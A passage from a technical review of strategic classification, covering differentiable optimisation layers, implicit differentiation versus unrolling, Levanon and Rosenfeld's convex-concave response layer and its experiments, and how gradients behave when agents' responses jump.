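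Keeping the maps affine requires restricting how users write problems. For example, users cannot multiply two parameters together, so an agent's problem cannot contain the product of a gain u and a weight vector w if both are parameters. They can instead compute uw beforehand, in the ordinary part of the network, and pass it in as one parameter.

With this structure, the software analyses a problem once and afterwards only multiplies matrices. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, preparing a logistic regression problem for the solver took 1.5 milliseconds instead of 18.9. Their layer was about as fast as the OptNet solver on dense quadratic programs and about five times as fast on sparse ones, in which most coefficients are zero. The current version of CVXPY, which Zhang, Nobel and colleagues (2026) describe in *CVXPY 1.9*, keeps the same design but allows a quadratic term in the objective,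 so a squared-distance cost no longer has to be expressed with a cone.

### How fast are the newest solvers?

Agrawal and colleagues' software, CVXPYLayers, computed derivatives only on the CPU, so training a network on a GPU required copying data back and forth at every step. *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program* (2025) presents a library that computes the derivatives on the GPU, for many problems at a time. *Pinet* (2025) specialises in projections, the kind of problem an applicant solves when looking for the nearest accepted point. On a small benchmark, 25 passes over the training data took about 10 minutes with CVXPYLayers, 28 seconds with Pinet on a CPU and 4 seconds with Pinet on a GPU, with solutions of similar quality.

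Two systems from late 2026 aim at large problems. Yang, Magoon and colleagues (2026), in *dOPT*, take a solution from any solver and replace the original problem with a quadratic program that has only equality constraints, and that has the same solution and the same derivative. One symmetric linear system then gives the gradient. They compared dOPT with CVXPYLayers on random problems with second-order cones, and the times in milliseconds were:

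| Problem size | dOPT, solution | dOPT, gradient | CVXPYLayers, solution | CVXPYLayers, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 260 | 7.2 | 153 | 773 |
| 500 | 64,055 | 184 | 160,960 | 83,147 |

At size 500, dOPT computed the gradient about 450 times as fast as CVXPYLayers. At size 20, which is closer to the number of features a loan applicant has, the two took about the same time to compute the gradient. CVXPYLayers was four times as fast overall at that size because dOPT used a different solver that was slower on small problems.

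Zhao, Zaretskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)*, describe Nvidia's GPU solver for choosing investment portfolios. It solved a problem and computed the gradient 101 to 137 times as fast as CVXPYLayers for 5,000 assets, but the advantage shrinks as the problems get smaller, and was 17 to 30 times for 1,000 assets. The gradient takes one extra linear solve, however many steps the solver needed. Solving up to 16 problems together was no faster than solving them one after another.

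Strategic classification requires solving thousands of tiny problems at every training step, so the gains on problems with 5,000 variables are weak evidence of how much it would benefit. Pinet and the older batch solver from OptNet are a closer fit.

### Unrolling the solver

The main alternative to implicit differentiation is unrolling, which treats the solver's steps as layers of a network and applies the chain rule through all of them. In the worked example, suppose the solver uses gradient descent with a step size of 1/8. Each step replaces z with z − (4(z − x) − θ)/8, which halves the derivative dz/dθ and then adds 1/8. Starting from zero, the derivative is 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.219 after the first three steps, and it approaches the exact value of 0.25.

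Unrolling is simple because automatic differentiation computes the whole derivative. Even when the solver stops early, unrolling gives the exact derivative of whatever the solver returned. Its main drawback is memory use, because backpropagation needs every intermediate value of z. For an agent with ten features and a solver that takes 1,000 steps, that means storing 10,000 numbers, while implicit differentiation needs only the final ten. Programmers can store a few of the steps and recompute the others, which saves memory but takes longer. *Optimistix* (2024), a Python library of solvers, offers this as an option but uses implicit differentiation by default.

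Unrolling also requires a solver whose steps have derivatives. Amos and Kolter point out that solvers for constrained problems often project onto the constraints at each step, and that differentiating through those projections can be difficult. Agrawal and colleagues add that unrolling needs a separate implementation for each algorithm, whereas their method works with any solver of cone programs. Zucchet and Sacramento, however, call unrolling a strong alternative wherever it applies, and think it is hard to rule out either approach without trying both.

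A learner can also keep only the last few steps. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, review a result that connects this shortcut with implicit differentiation. If the solver is already at the solution, differentiating through K further steps is the same as replacing H⁻¹ with the first K terms of the series

H⁻¹ = α[I + (I − αH) + (I − αH)² + …]

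where α is the step size. In the worked example, this shortcut leads the learner to a different classifier for each K:

| Steps differentiated | Estimated dz/dθ | Weight θ that training reaches | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.33 | −0.889 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 1.60 | −0.960 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 1.78 | −0.988 |
| 4 | 0.234 | 1.94 | −0.999 |
| all | 0.25 | 2 | −1.000 |

With no steps, only the direct derivative remains and training ends at the stable point. Each additional step brings the result closer to the optimal point. In this example, a single step removes almost two thirds of the extra loss from repeated retraining.

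A cruder one-step method sets α to 1, which replaces H with the identity matrix. Zucchet and Sacramento recommend approximations that avoid second derivatives of the inner problem when performance is not the priority, because they need little tuning. But here H is 4, so the method estimates dz/dθ as 1, four times its true value. The estimated total derivative is −0.25θ − 1, which is negative for every positive θ, so training increases the weight forever. Replacing H with the identity is safe only if the agents' costs are on a suitable scale.

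### How errors in the response affect the gradient

A solver stops when its answer is accurate enough, so the learner differentiates at a slightly wrong point. Zucchet and Sacramento give a bound, originally due to Pedregosa, on the resulting error in implicit differentiation. If the response is off by at most δ and the solution π of the linear system by at most δ′, the total derivative is off by at most C(δ + δ′) for some constant C. In the worked example, an error of 0.001 in the agent's feature changes the total derivative by 0.001.

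Equilibrium propagation avoids second derivatives but is more sensitive to solver errors than implicit differentiation. The learner solves the agent's problem once as usual and once with a small multiple β of the learner's loss added, then compares the two solutions. In the worked example at θ = 1, this gives −0.5025 for β = 0.01, close to the true total derivative of −0.5. But because the method divides the difference between the solutions by β, an error of 0.001 in one of them becomes an error of about 0.1 in the derivative. A larger β reduces this problem but makes the approximation itself worse. With the best β, the bound on the error grows with the square root of the solvers' errors, whereas for implicit differentiation it grows in proportion to them.

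The bound for implicit differentiation assumes that the inner problem is smooth and has no constraints. Near a kink, a small error in the solution can cause a much larger error in the derivative. If an applicant's true position is just inside the accepting region and the solver puts them on the boundary with a small positive multiplier, the computed derivative with respect to b is (0.12, 0.16) when it should be zero. Yang and colleagues list the need for accurate solutions among dOPT's limitations.

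### When the conditions fail

Implicit differentiation of a constrained convex problem needs a unique solution and an invertible system. Yang and colleagues assume three properties that together provide both: strict complementarity, which rules out applicants who sit on the boundary with a zero multiplier; non-degeneracy, which makes the multipliers unique; and a second-order condition, which means that the objective curves upwards in the directions that the constraints leave open. For quadratic programs, Amos and Kolter prove that the solution has a derivative at almost every value of the parameters if no equality constraint is redundant and the matrix Q in the quadratic term is positive definite, meaning that the objective curves upwards in every direction. Kinks like the one at (0.6, 0.8) still occur at the remaining values.

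A unique solution can split into several as a parameter changes. Zucchet and Sacramento give the example of the function z⁴ − θz². Its only minimum is at z = 0 when θ is negative, but when θ is positive it has two equally good minima, at z = ±√(θ/2), and an agent could choose either. At θ = 0, where the split occurs, H is zero and the formula fails.

Some problems have a range of solutions. Suppose an applicant has money in two accounts, the bank's classifier rewards the total, and the applicant's cost depends only on the total. The applicant's problem then fixes the total but not how much goes into each account, so H is not invertible and infinitely many Jacobians satisfy the differentiated equations. Vicol and colleagues define the standard choice as the smallest of these Jacobians, which here splits any increase equally between the accounts. The applicant's problem gives no reason for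 an equal split, so if the bank's loss depends on one account more than the other, the gradient of that loss depends partly on an assumption about how people choose between equally good options.

Software does not necessarily stop when the linear system has no unique solution. Agrawal and colleagues' layer instead computes a least-squares solution, which they call a heuristic. Training then continues with a result that is not a derivative but may still be a useful direction.

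Linear programs, which have a linear objective and linear constraints, fail in a different way, because the derivative of the solution is zero almost everywhere and so is useless for training. Suppose an applicant can raise a feature from 0 to at most 1, and gains θ and loses 0.5 for each unit of increase. The best response is 1 if θ is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where the response jumps and has no derivative. In general, the solution of a linear program is at a corner of the permitted region, and small changes in the objective almost always leave it at the same corner.

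A common remedy is to subtract a small quadratic term, τz²/2, from the applicant's payoff. With τ = 0.1, the response rises steadily from 0 to 1 as θ goes from 0.5 to 0.6. The derivative is 10 within that band and still zero outside it. A larger τ widens the band but makes the modelled applicant behave less like the real one.

Choices between separate options have the same problem. Alesiani (2023), in *Implicit Bilevel Optimization*, notes that the gradient is zero almost everywhere when the variables are discrete, and reviews ways to estimate a substitute. One is to add random noise to the inputs and average over many solutions, but the estimates vary a lot from one sample to the next. Another is to shift the inputs slightly in the direction of the loss gradient, solve the problem again and estimate the substitute from the change in the solution.

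### What the convergence theorems assume

Training can fail even when the gradients are exact. Theorems about bilevel programs guarantee convergence, but under conditions that agents' problems often violate. In *Amortized Implicit Differentiation for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, Arbel and Mairal (2021) make the typical assumptions that the inner problem has no constraints, that its objective is strongly convex, and that the objective's second derivatives and the gradient of the outer loss change gradually. The total loss is then smooth, and gradient descent approaches a point where the total derivative is zero. This point need not minimize the total loss unless that loss is convex.

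Arbel and Mairal's algorithm starts each computation of the inner solution and of the vector π from the previous result. They prove that, with these warm starts, the amount of computation grows with the required accuracy at the same rate as for a method that is given unbiased gradients. It also depends on κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the inner objective. When the total loss is not convex and the data arrive in random batches, the bound on computation grows with the ninth power of κ, so doubling κ multiplies the bound by 512.

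The credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues satisfies the conditions on the inner problem. All the features that its applicants can change are equally hard to change, so κ is 1. An applicant who finds it much harder to raise their income than to open a credit line would have a larger κ.

The inner problems in strategic classification are smaller than those this theory addresses. If the inner problem is training a neural network, H has a row for each weight, and the learner can only approximate the solution. With 18,357 applicants and ten features each, the full inner problem has 183,570 variables, but no applicant's choice affects another's, so it splits into 18,357 problems with ten variables each, which a learner can solve almost exactly. Warm starts help less, because a learner that trains on random batches may not return to an applicant until the classifier has changed a lot.

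The harder part is that an agent's problem may not be smooth or convex. The theorems leave out the constraints that applicants face, and projecting onto a constraint produces kinks where the total loss is not smooth. A yes-or-no decision also makes the gain a step, which is flat on both sides of the boundary. If the cost is squared distance, the slope of cost minus gain is therefore zero at the applicant's original features. A solver that searches for a zero slope can stop there, and implicit differentiation then gives dz/dθ = 0, even for an applicant who would cross the boundary to get a loan. Replacing the step with a smooth S-shaped curve gives the gain a slope, but the lower half of the curve bends upwards, so cost minus gain may no longer be convex and can have two separate minima, one near the original features and one near the boundary. Implicit differentiation tracks only the minimum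 the solver found, so it misses the point at which the other becomes the better choice.

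## How was a differentiable response layer built, and did it work?

When a classifier makes a yes-or-no decision, an agent's problem of choosing how to respond is neither smooth nor convex, so a convex optimisation layer cannot solve it directly. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld replaced it with a short series of smooth concave problems, which such a layer can solve because maximising a concave payoff is the same as minimising a convex cost. They then differentiated through the solution of the last problem. Their response layer takes an agent's original features and the classifier's weights, and outputs the features the agent presents in response. The learner computes an ordinary surrogate loss on this output and trains by gradient descent.

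### Smoothing the decision

Levanon and Rosenfeld use the convention in which the decision is −1 or +1, so acceptance is worth 2 to a rejected agent. In the agent's payoff, they replace the decision with an S-shaped function of the score s:

σ(s) = ½√((s/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½√((s/τ − 1)² + 1)

This function rises from −1 to +1, and the temperature τ controls how steeply. A score of 1 gives 0.62 when τ is 1 and 0.98 when τ is 0.2. As τ shrinks, the curve approaches the hard decision.

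They chose this curve because it is the sum of a convex and a concave function. The expression √(u² + 1) is the length of the vector (u, 1), and length is convex. The first term is therefore convex, and the second, which is minus a length, is concave. With a linear score and a convex cost, the agent's smoothed payoff is

σ(w·x′ + b) − c(x, x′)

and every part of it is concave except the first term of σ.

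### The convex-concave procedure

Yuille and Rangarajan introduced the convex-concave procedure in 2003 for problems of this kind. *CCCP is Frank-Wolfe in disguise* (2022) lists among its special cases the EM algorithm, a standard way of fitting statistical models to incomplete data. Applied to an agent, the procedure has four steps:

1. Start at the agent's original features.
2. Compute the slope g of the convex term at the current point, and replace the term with the straight line g·x′.
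3. Solve the resulting concave problem, which is to maximise g·x′ − ½√(((w·x′ + b)/τ − 1)² + 1) − c(x, x′).
4. Move to the solution and return to step 2, until the point hardly changes.

A convex function never lies below its tangent. If the line is tangent to the convex term at the current point, the simplified payoff equals the smoothed payoff there and never exceeds it elsewhere. Moving to the solution of the simplified problem therefore never makes the smoothed agent worse off.

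Suppose an applicant has a single feature with a weight of 1, starts with a score of −1, and loses utility equal to the square of the distance they move. With τ = 1, the applicant has moved 0.218 after the first step, then 0.270, 0.281 and 0.284, and barely moves after that. In Levanon and Rosenfeld's experiments, most runs also stopped within five steps. A real applicant would move the full distance of 1, because crossing the boundary adds 2 to their utility and moving there subtracts only 1, so the smoothed response can be far from the true one.

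Levanon and Rosenfeld state that the procedure converges to a local maximum. The theorem in *Convergence guarantees for a class of non-convex and non-smooth optimization problems* (2018) proves only that every point the procedure settles towards is stationary, meaning that the payoff has zero slope there. The theorem's smoothness conditions hold for a squared-distance cost but not for a cost with a kink. *Disciplined Convex-Concave Programming* (2016), on which Levanon and Rosenfeld based their code, calls the procedure a heuristic for finding a local optimum.

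### Is the gradient exact?

The final point is the exact solution of the last concave problem. Levanon and Rosenfeld pass that problem to the software of Agrawal and colleagues, which differentiates its solution with respect to w and b. The problem fits the software's rules because the parameters multiply only the unknown x′, not each other.

The problem also contains the slope g, which the layer receives as another parameter. This slope depends on the classifier both through its formula, which includes w and b, and through the point at which the procedure computes it. Levanon and Rosenfeld don't specify whether their software follows either dependency in the backward pass. If it doesn't, the gradient is an approximation.

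The difference can be large. Suppose the bank raises the threshold for the applicant who started with a score of −1. The derivatives with respect to the threshold are:

| What the learner differentiates | Applicant's new position | Applicant's new score |
|---|---|---|
| The smoothed response, exactly | −0.24 | −1.24 |
| The last problem, with g's formula but not the point where it is computed | −0.18 | −1.18 |
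| The last problem, with g held fixed | +0.03 | −0.97 |
| Nothing (the direct derivative only) | 0 | −1.00 |

The exact derivative of the applicant's position with respect to the threshold is negative, because a higher threshold puts the applicant on a flatter part of the S-shaped curve, where effort gains less. With g held fixed, the computed derivative has the wrong sign, and the gradient is almost the same as one that omits the indirect derivative. Including g's formula, which is the same as differentiating only the last step of the procedure, recovers about four fifths of the indirect derivative.

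All four versions would push the threshold in the same direction, so training could succeed with any of them. Levanon and Rosenfeld's experiments can't show how much the indirect derivative contributed, because they include no baseline that trains on agents' responses while ignoring how those responses change with the classifier.

Smoothing gives the learner a gradient from applicants who would otherwise land exactly on the boundary. With smoothing, these applicants stop short of the boundary or go past it, and their scores change when the threshold does.

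### Results on spam, credit and fraud data

Levanon and Rosenfeld trained on original features and tested on features that simulated agents had changed. They compared the response layer with a blind baseline and, as a benchmark, with the blind baseline's accuracy when nobody responds. For each dataset, they used 60% of the examples for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over several random splits.

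The first experiment repeated Hardt and colleagues' test on the Apontador spam reviews. Their algorithm assumes a linear cost, max{0, v·(x′ − x)}, which agents incur only when they raise the sum of their features weighted by v. Every agent can therefore be accepted at no cost unless the classifier's weights are exactly proportional to v. To avoid this, the experiment gave the simulated agents a mixed cost, with weight 1 − γ on the linear cost and γ on squared distance.

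| Method | Accuracy on spam data |
|---|---|
| Blind baseline, nobody responds | 81% |
| Blind baseline, after responses | about 54% |
| Hardt and colleagues, γ near 0 | about 69% |
| Hardt and colleagues, larger γ | falls quickly to 50% |
| Response layer, γ of 0.2 or more | about 80% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The response layer recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but it trained with the simulated agents' actual mixed cost, while Hardt and colleagues' algorithm can only use the linear part. The accuracy gap between the two methods therefore mainly shows the benefit of a method that accepts any convex cost.

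The other tests used squared-distance costs and three more datasets. The first covers 30,000 credit-card holders, some of whom defaulted. Levanon and Rosenfeld used a balanced subset of 3,000 to shorten training, after finding that larger samples did not change performance. The second has 984 card transactions, half of them fraudulent, and the third follows 422 firms over time, including some that went bankrupt. Levanon and Rosenfeld multiplied the cost by 0.5, 1 or 2 to vary how far agents would move. The response layer beat the blind baseline by a clear margin in every case and came close to the benchmark.

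For linear classifiers, training as usual and then shifting the boundary could have worked as well. In all of these tests the cost depends only on the change x′ − x, so every agent can raise their score by the same maximum amount, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's proof covers this case. Levanon and Rosenfeld's results show that training through the layer finds a good classifier. They didn't test the shifted boundary as a baseline, so the results don't show that linear classifiers need such training in this case.

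### The recurrent network

For the firms, Levanon and Rosenfeld used a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. Each firm has up to 14 time steps with 83 features each. A firm can change only its latest figures, since its history is fixed. The network's score is

w·x′ + v·h + b

where x′ is the latest set of features and h is a summary of the earlier ones in ten numbers. The summary can be any function of the history, but the score is linear in x′, so the response layer works without modification.

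The layer beat a blind recurrent network by roughly 15 percentage points at every history length Levanon and Rosenfeld tried, and nearly matched the benchmark with at least two time steps of history. With 422 firms, each test set has only about 84, so one firm changes the accuracy on a split by more than a percentage point. The simple shift would work here too, because the history only gives each firm its own constant and all firms share the weights w.

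In *[Re] Strategic classification made practical* (2022), Kolkman, Athmer and colleagues reproduced the original results with the same data and settings. They then added agents who do not respond. The accuracy of linear models fell in proportion to the number of these agents, while the recurrent network did well regardless of how many there were. They concluded that this limits the claim that the method is flexible and practical.

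The five loan applicants show why a linear rule does worse when some people don't respond to it. At a threshold of 2.5, the bank accepts the creditworthy applicant at 1.8 only if they raise their score to 2.5. If they don't know the rule or don't bother to respond, the bank rejects a customer who would have repaid. If the bank lowers the threshold enough to accept them without a response, the applicant at 1.4, who will default, can respond and be accepted too.

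### Penalties for harm to applicants

Accuracy leaves the learner some freedom. In the loan example, where each applicant has a reach of 1, every threshold from 2.4 up to just below 2.8 classifies all five applicants correctly. The two who would repay spend 0.6 between them at the lowest of these thresholds and almost 1.2 at the highest. Levanon and Rosenfeld use this freedom by adding a penalty to the training loss, multiplied by a number λ that sets its weight. They propose three penalties:

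- **Social burden** is the least that people with a positive label must pay to be accepted, a measure that Milli and colleagues introduced in 2019. The penalty is the sum of these costs. Each cost is the solution of a convex problem, so the learner can compute and differentiate it without smoothing.
- **Expected utility** is the average decision minus the average cost. The penalty is minus the total utility of everyone in the training set.
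- **Recourse** is a rejected person's ability to win acceptance by a change they are willing to make. The penalty is large for someone whom the classifier rejects both before and after they respond. In symbols, it is the sum over people of S(−f(x)) · S(−f(Δ(x))), where f is the score and S is the standard logistic curve, which runs from 0 to 1.

In the loan example, a small burden penalty selects a threshold of 2.4, with no loss of accuracy. A larger penalty pushes the threshold below 2.4, and the applicant at 1.4 then gets a loan and defaults. The other two penalties can conflict with accuracy sooner because they also count people with negative labels. Total utility in the example is highest when the bank lends to everyone, although that is the correct decision for only two of the five applicants. The recourse penalty favors classifiers that rejected people can get past, including the defaulters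 the learner was trying to stop.

Levanon and Rosenfeld tested the penalties on the credit-card data by training with different values of λ. For all three, a mild penalty greatly improved the outcome for applicants with little or no loss of accuracy, and larger improvements reduced accuracy more. The experiment doesn't measure real hardship, since the simulation assumes the cost of changing a feature.

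### Costs the bank can change, and limits on movement

Levanon and Rosenfeld also ran tests on synthetic data with two features, where they could see what the classifier was doing. In one, the learner could change the agents' cost as well as the classifier, much as a bank that issues credit cards has some influence over how hard it is to get another card. The data had two groups that differed only in the first feature. Under the initial cost, agents could raise the first feature at no cost if they lowered the second by the same amount, so a classifier that used only the first feature would fail. The best classifier under the initial cost was 72% accurate. A learner that adjusted the cost and the classifier together reached 97%, and one given the best cost from the start reached 100%. In another test, a learner with a wrong estimate of the cost recovered much of its lost accuracy when it was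 trained to handle a range of possible costs.

Another test restricted how agents could change their features, because real features tend to vary together and a person usually can't change one without changing others. The simulated agents had to stay on the curve x₂ = −x₁², and their label was the sign of x₁. The learner wasn't given the curve. It trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, to estimate the curve's direction at each point. It then added a linear constraint to each agent's problem so that the modelled agent could move only in that direction.

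| Learner | Accuracy after responses |
|---|---|
| Assumes agents can move anywhere | 52% |
| Blind baseline | 89% |
| Response layer with the estimated directions | 98% |

A straight line could separate the two groups perfectly if nobody moved. The learner that expected agents to move freely did much worse than the one that expected no response, so a response model can do harm if it is wrong about what people can do. This test also shows the layer's main advantage over shifting the boundary. Some agents here can move farther towards the boundary than others, and a user can account for that by adding a constraint to the layer.

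### Limits of the method

The score must be linear in whatever agents change, because otherwise the pieces of σ are no longer convex and concave. Features that agents can't change may enter the score in any way, as the firms' histories do. Levanon and Rosenfeld suggest another way to use a neural network, in which agents change the values in its last hidden layer, where the score is linear. The cost then has to apply to the hidden units as well. Levanon and Rosenfeld defend this for networks whose hidden units correspond to real properties that people can change. In most networks the hidden units don't, and a bank that can estimate the cost of paying off a debt has no way to estimate the cost of changing a hidden unit.

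The procedure can also miss the agent's best response. With a squared-distance cost and weights of length 1, the smoothed payoff is concave when τ is 1, so it has only one maximum, but it can have two when τ is 0.2. The applicant with an initial score of −1 then has one maximum 0.02 from their starting point, with a payoff of −0.98, and a better one just past the boundary, with a payoff of −0.82. The procedure starts at the original features, so it stops at the first maximum and the modelled applicant stays rejected.

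This matters for the evaluation because Levanon and Rosenfeld trained with τ = 1 but simulated the test responses with τ = 0.2, which is closer to a hard decision but still not one. If they used the same procedure for the test, applicants in this example would cross only from within about 0.66 of the boundary, while an applicant who responded optimally would cross from as far as 1.41. The test would then understate how much people game the classifier. Levanon and Rosenfeld report that their results were robust to changes in τ, and the blind baseline's fall to 54% on the spam data shows that many simulated agents did cross. Even so, the test agents resemble the ones used in training. The responses in every experiment came from a formula, so none of the results show whether real spammers, borrowers or firms would respond this way.

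The strategic loss is generally not convex in w and b, so gradient descent may stop at a poor classifier even if the layer computes every response correctly.

### What has replaced the layer

For linear classifiers with distance costs, the learner no longer needs the layer. In 2022 Levanon and Rosenfeld introduced the strategic hinge, a surrogate loss whose margin accounts for how far agents can move, so the learner doesn't have to compute their responses. They compared it on synthetic data with an ordinary hinge loss applied to agents' changed features. The response layer takes the same approach as that ordinary hinge, but with a different loss. On easy problems both hinge losses reached about the best possible accuracy, but the strategic hinge needed fewer training examples. On a harder problem, the ordinary hinge missed the optimum even on the training data.

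For neural networks, *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* writes the agent's problem as finding the accepted point that minimizes the agent's cost function, so it doesn't need a smoothed decision or a linear score. It also compares training with the indirect derivative to training on the same responses without it, a comparison that was missing in 2021.

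## What happens to the gradient when responses jump?

Levanon and Rosenfeld smoothed the agents' decision because an exact best response provides very little useful gradient. An agent who moves lands on the decision boundary wherever the learner puts it, so the agent's score stays the same when the classifier changes. An agent at the limit of their reach switches abruptly between moving and staying put, and differentiating each agent's response separately misses that switch. These problems have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the other.

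### Agents who land on the boundary

For the applicant who moved from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the direct and indirect derivatives of the score cancelled: with respect to w, (0.6, 0.8) + (−0.6, −0.8) = 0. This does not depend on the numbers chosen. An agent who lands on the boundary satisfies w·z = b for every nearby w and b, and differentiating that equation with respect to w gives

z + (dz/dw)ᵀw = 0

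The two terms are the direct and indirect derivatives of the score, so they cancel for any loss that depends on the features only through the score. They also cancel when the boundary is curved. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* requires that any agent who moves reach a small positive score, and the score of an agent who stops exactly there also stays constant as the classifier changes.

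Other costs lead to the same result. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who pay a fixed price per unit for raising each feature. These agents raise only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and they stop at the boundary. With weights of 3 and 4 and equal prices, everyone who moves raises the second feature. If the first weight rises above 4, they all switch to the first feature, so their positions jump while their scores stay at zero.

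Every agent on the boundary has a hinge loss of 1 and a logistic loss of 0.693, whatever their label. Levanon and Rosenfeld warned in 2022 that applying the ordinary hinge loss to features that agents have changed can make margins meaningless. This is one reason they proposed the strategic hinge.

A zero derivative is correct for an agent well within reach, because a small change in the classifier does not alter the decision they receive. But it can mislead a learner who needs to make a large change. Suppose the bank with five applicants starts at a threshold of 1.6, keeps the weight on the credit score at 1, and minimises the total hinge loss. The defaulters at 0.9 and 1.4 move to the boundary and add a constant loss of 1 each. The applicant at 1.8 adds 0.8, which shrinks as the threshold falls. Following the exact derivative, the bank lowers its threshold to 1.4 and stops there. This reduces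 the total loss from 2.8 to 2.6, with 60% accuracy. At a threshold of 2.4, the loss would be 1.8 and every decision would be correct. The derivative does not lead the bank there because the loss rises between 1.6 and 2.4 except for sudden drops at 1.9 and 2.4, where a defaulter gives up.

### The missing boundary term

In a large population, many small drops like these blend into a smooth curve. Suppose half of all applicants will repay and have a feature drawn from a normal distribution with mean +1 and standard deviation 1. The other half will default, and their feature has mean −1 and the same spread. Everyone has a reach of 1, so a bank that publishes a threshold t accepts everyone whose original feature is at least t − 1. Its error rate is

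E(t) = ½Φ(t − 2) + ½[1 − Φ(t)]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The first term counts rejected repayers and the second counts accepted defaulters. A threshold of 0 gives 73.9% accuracy, and the best threshold, 1, gives 84.1%.

The slope of the error is ½φ(t − 2) − ½φ(t), where φ is the normal density. At t = 0 this is ½(0.054 − 0.399) = −0.172, so the bank should raise its threshold. But the error on any single applicant is either 0 or 1, and a small enough change in the threshold doesn't change it, so the derivative for each applicant is zero, and so is the average of those derivatives.

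The two answers differ because the threshold also determines which applicants move. Let p(x) be the density of applicants, ℓ_out(x) the loss on an applicant who is out of reach, and ℓ_in(x) the loss on everyone else. The average loss is

R(t) = ∫ ℓ_out(x) p(x) dx over x < t − 1, plus ∫ ℓ_in(x) p(x) dx over x ≥ t − 1

The threshold appears inside the integrals and also in their limits. Leibniz's rule for differentiating an integral with moving limits gives

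dR/dt = (average per-applicant derivative) + p(t − 1) · [ℓ_out(t − 1) − ℓ_in(t − 1)]

The last part, the boundary term, is the density of applicants at the limit of their reach multiplied by the change in loss when one of them gives up. At t = 0 these applicants have a feature value of −1. When the threshold rises slightly, they give up, so the defaulters among them change from errors to correct decisions and the repayers do the opposite, which gives the −0.172.

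A surrogate loss has the same gap. These are the slopes at a threshold of 0, with the weight fixed at 1:

| Loss | Average per-applicant derivative | Boundary term | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0 | −0.172 | −0.172 |
| Hinge loss on changed features | +0.103 | −0.172 | −0.070 |

For the hinge loss, leaving out the boundary term reverses the sign of the gradient. A bank that follows only the per-applicant derivatives lowers its threshold to about −0.4 and gets 67% accuracy. If it includes the boundary term, it raises the threshold to 0.24 and gets 77.8%. The remaining gap to 84.1% comes from the hinge loss.

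The boundary can affect the gradient even though the probability that an applicant sits exactly on it is zero. Lee, Yu and Yang (2018) prove this in *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* for the problem of fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. They split the gradient into a part from the smooth regions and a part from the boundaries between them. In their counterexample, the smooth part is zero when the adjustable parameter is zero, but the true gradient is about −4.2.

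*Differentiable Integer Programming is not Differentiable* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows that a 2025 method for training neural networks to solve yes-or-no planning problems left this term out, and that later work inherited the error. The method's loss is smooth on average but jumps for almost every individual random draw. Sornwanee gives the simple example of a function that equals θ when a uniform random number between 0 and 1 is at most θ, and 0 otherwise. Its average is θ², with slope 2θ, but the average of the individual slopes is only θ. In one dimension, the incorrect gradient worked better for the 2025 method than the correct one would have, because it always pointed towards a feasible solution. Sornwanee suggests that this may explain the method's good results, and shows that the incorrect gradient does not always point towards a feasible solution in two dimensions.

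The boundary term is harder to estimate than to derive. When the boundary is flat, Lee and colleagues fix one coordinate so that the point lies on the boundary and draw the others at random. *Unbiased Monte Carlo Greeks for Discontinuous Payoffs* (2026) derives a similar correction for financial contracts whose payoff jumps. Both methods sample from a distribution the user has specified, but a bank has only a sample of applicants, none of them exactly on the boundary.

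The bank can instead count the applicants near the limit, which amounts to comparing the error at two nearby thresholds. In a sample of 1,000, about 45 applicants lie within 0.1 of the limit, and the estimated slope has a standard error of 0.03. Within 0.01 of the limit there are about five, and the standard error is 0.11, more than half the slope.

### Choosing a temperature

A smooth curve in place of the jump gives every applicant near the limit a derivative. In the example, the bank could treat the decision for an applicant with feature x as Φ((x + 1 − t)/τ), which rises from 0 to 1 around the limit. The temperature τ sets how gradual the rise is. At a threshold of 0, with 1,000 applicants, the results are:

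| Temperature τ | Slope of the smoothed error | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.089 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | −0.171 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | −0.172 | 0.080 |

At a high temperature, many applicants contribute to the gradient, but it estimates the slope of a different problem, here about half the true slope. At a low temperature, the estimate has almost no bias, but most applicants have a derivative of practically zero and the few near the limit have very large ones. Both drawbacks are tolerable at an intermediate temperature. In this example, the best threshold is 1 at every temperature because the two groups mirror each other. In a less symmetric population, smoothing would move the best threshold.

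Smoothing the agent's payoff, as the response layer does, adds a different error, because the modelled applicant may stop partway to the boundary.

### Adding noise to the agent's choice

*Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (Berthet, Blondel and colleagues, 2020) smooths a choice between separate options by adding random noise to the payoffs and averaging the resulting choices. Even a small change in the payoffs then alters how often each option is chosen, so the average choice has a derivative everywhere.

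Suppose the threshold is 2.5 and an applicant with a credit score of 1.4 would have to pay 1.1 for a loan worth 1. The applicant stays put. If the value of the loan varies with a standard deviation ε = 0.1, the applicant moves 16% of the time, and raising the threshold by 0.01 lowers that by about 2.4 percentage points. For normal noise Z, the derivative of the average choice with respect to the payoffs is

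E[(choice at payoffs + εZ) · Zᵀ] / ε

The learner estimates this by drawing noise, solving the agent's problem for each draw, and averaging. It can use any solver because it never differentiates the solver. The noise reduces the payoff by at most an amount proportional to ε, while the maximum rate at which the average choice can change grows as 1/ε, so choosing the noise level involves the same tradeoff as choosing the temperature.

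For problems with a linear objective, Berthet and colleagues show that adding noise is equivalent to subtracting a smooth penalty from the payoff. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2023) describes a one-to-one match of this kind for combinatorial problems. In the earlier linear program, for example, a population of applicants who each respond sharply, with unit costs spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.6, has exactly the same average response as the single applicant with the quadratic term.

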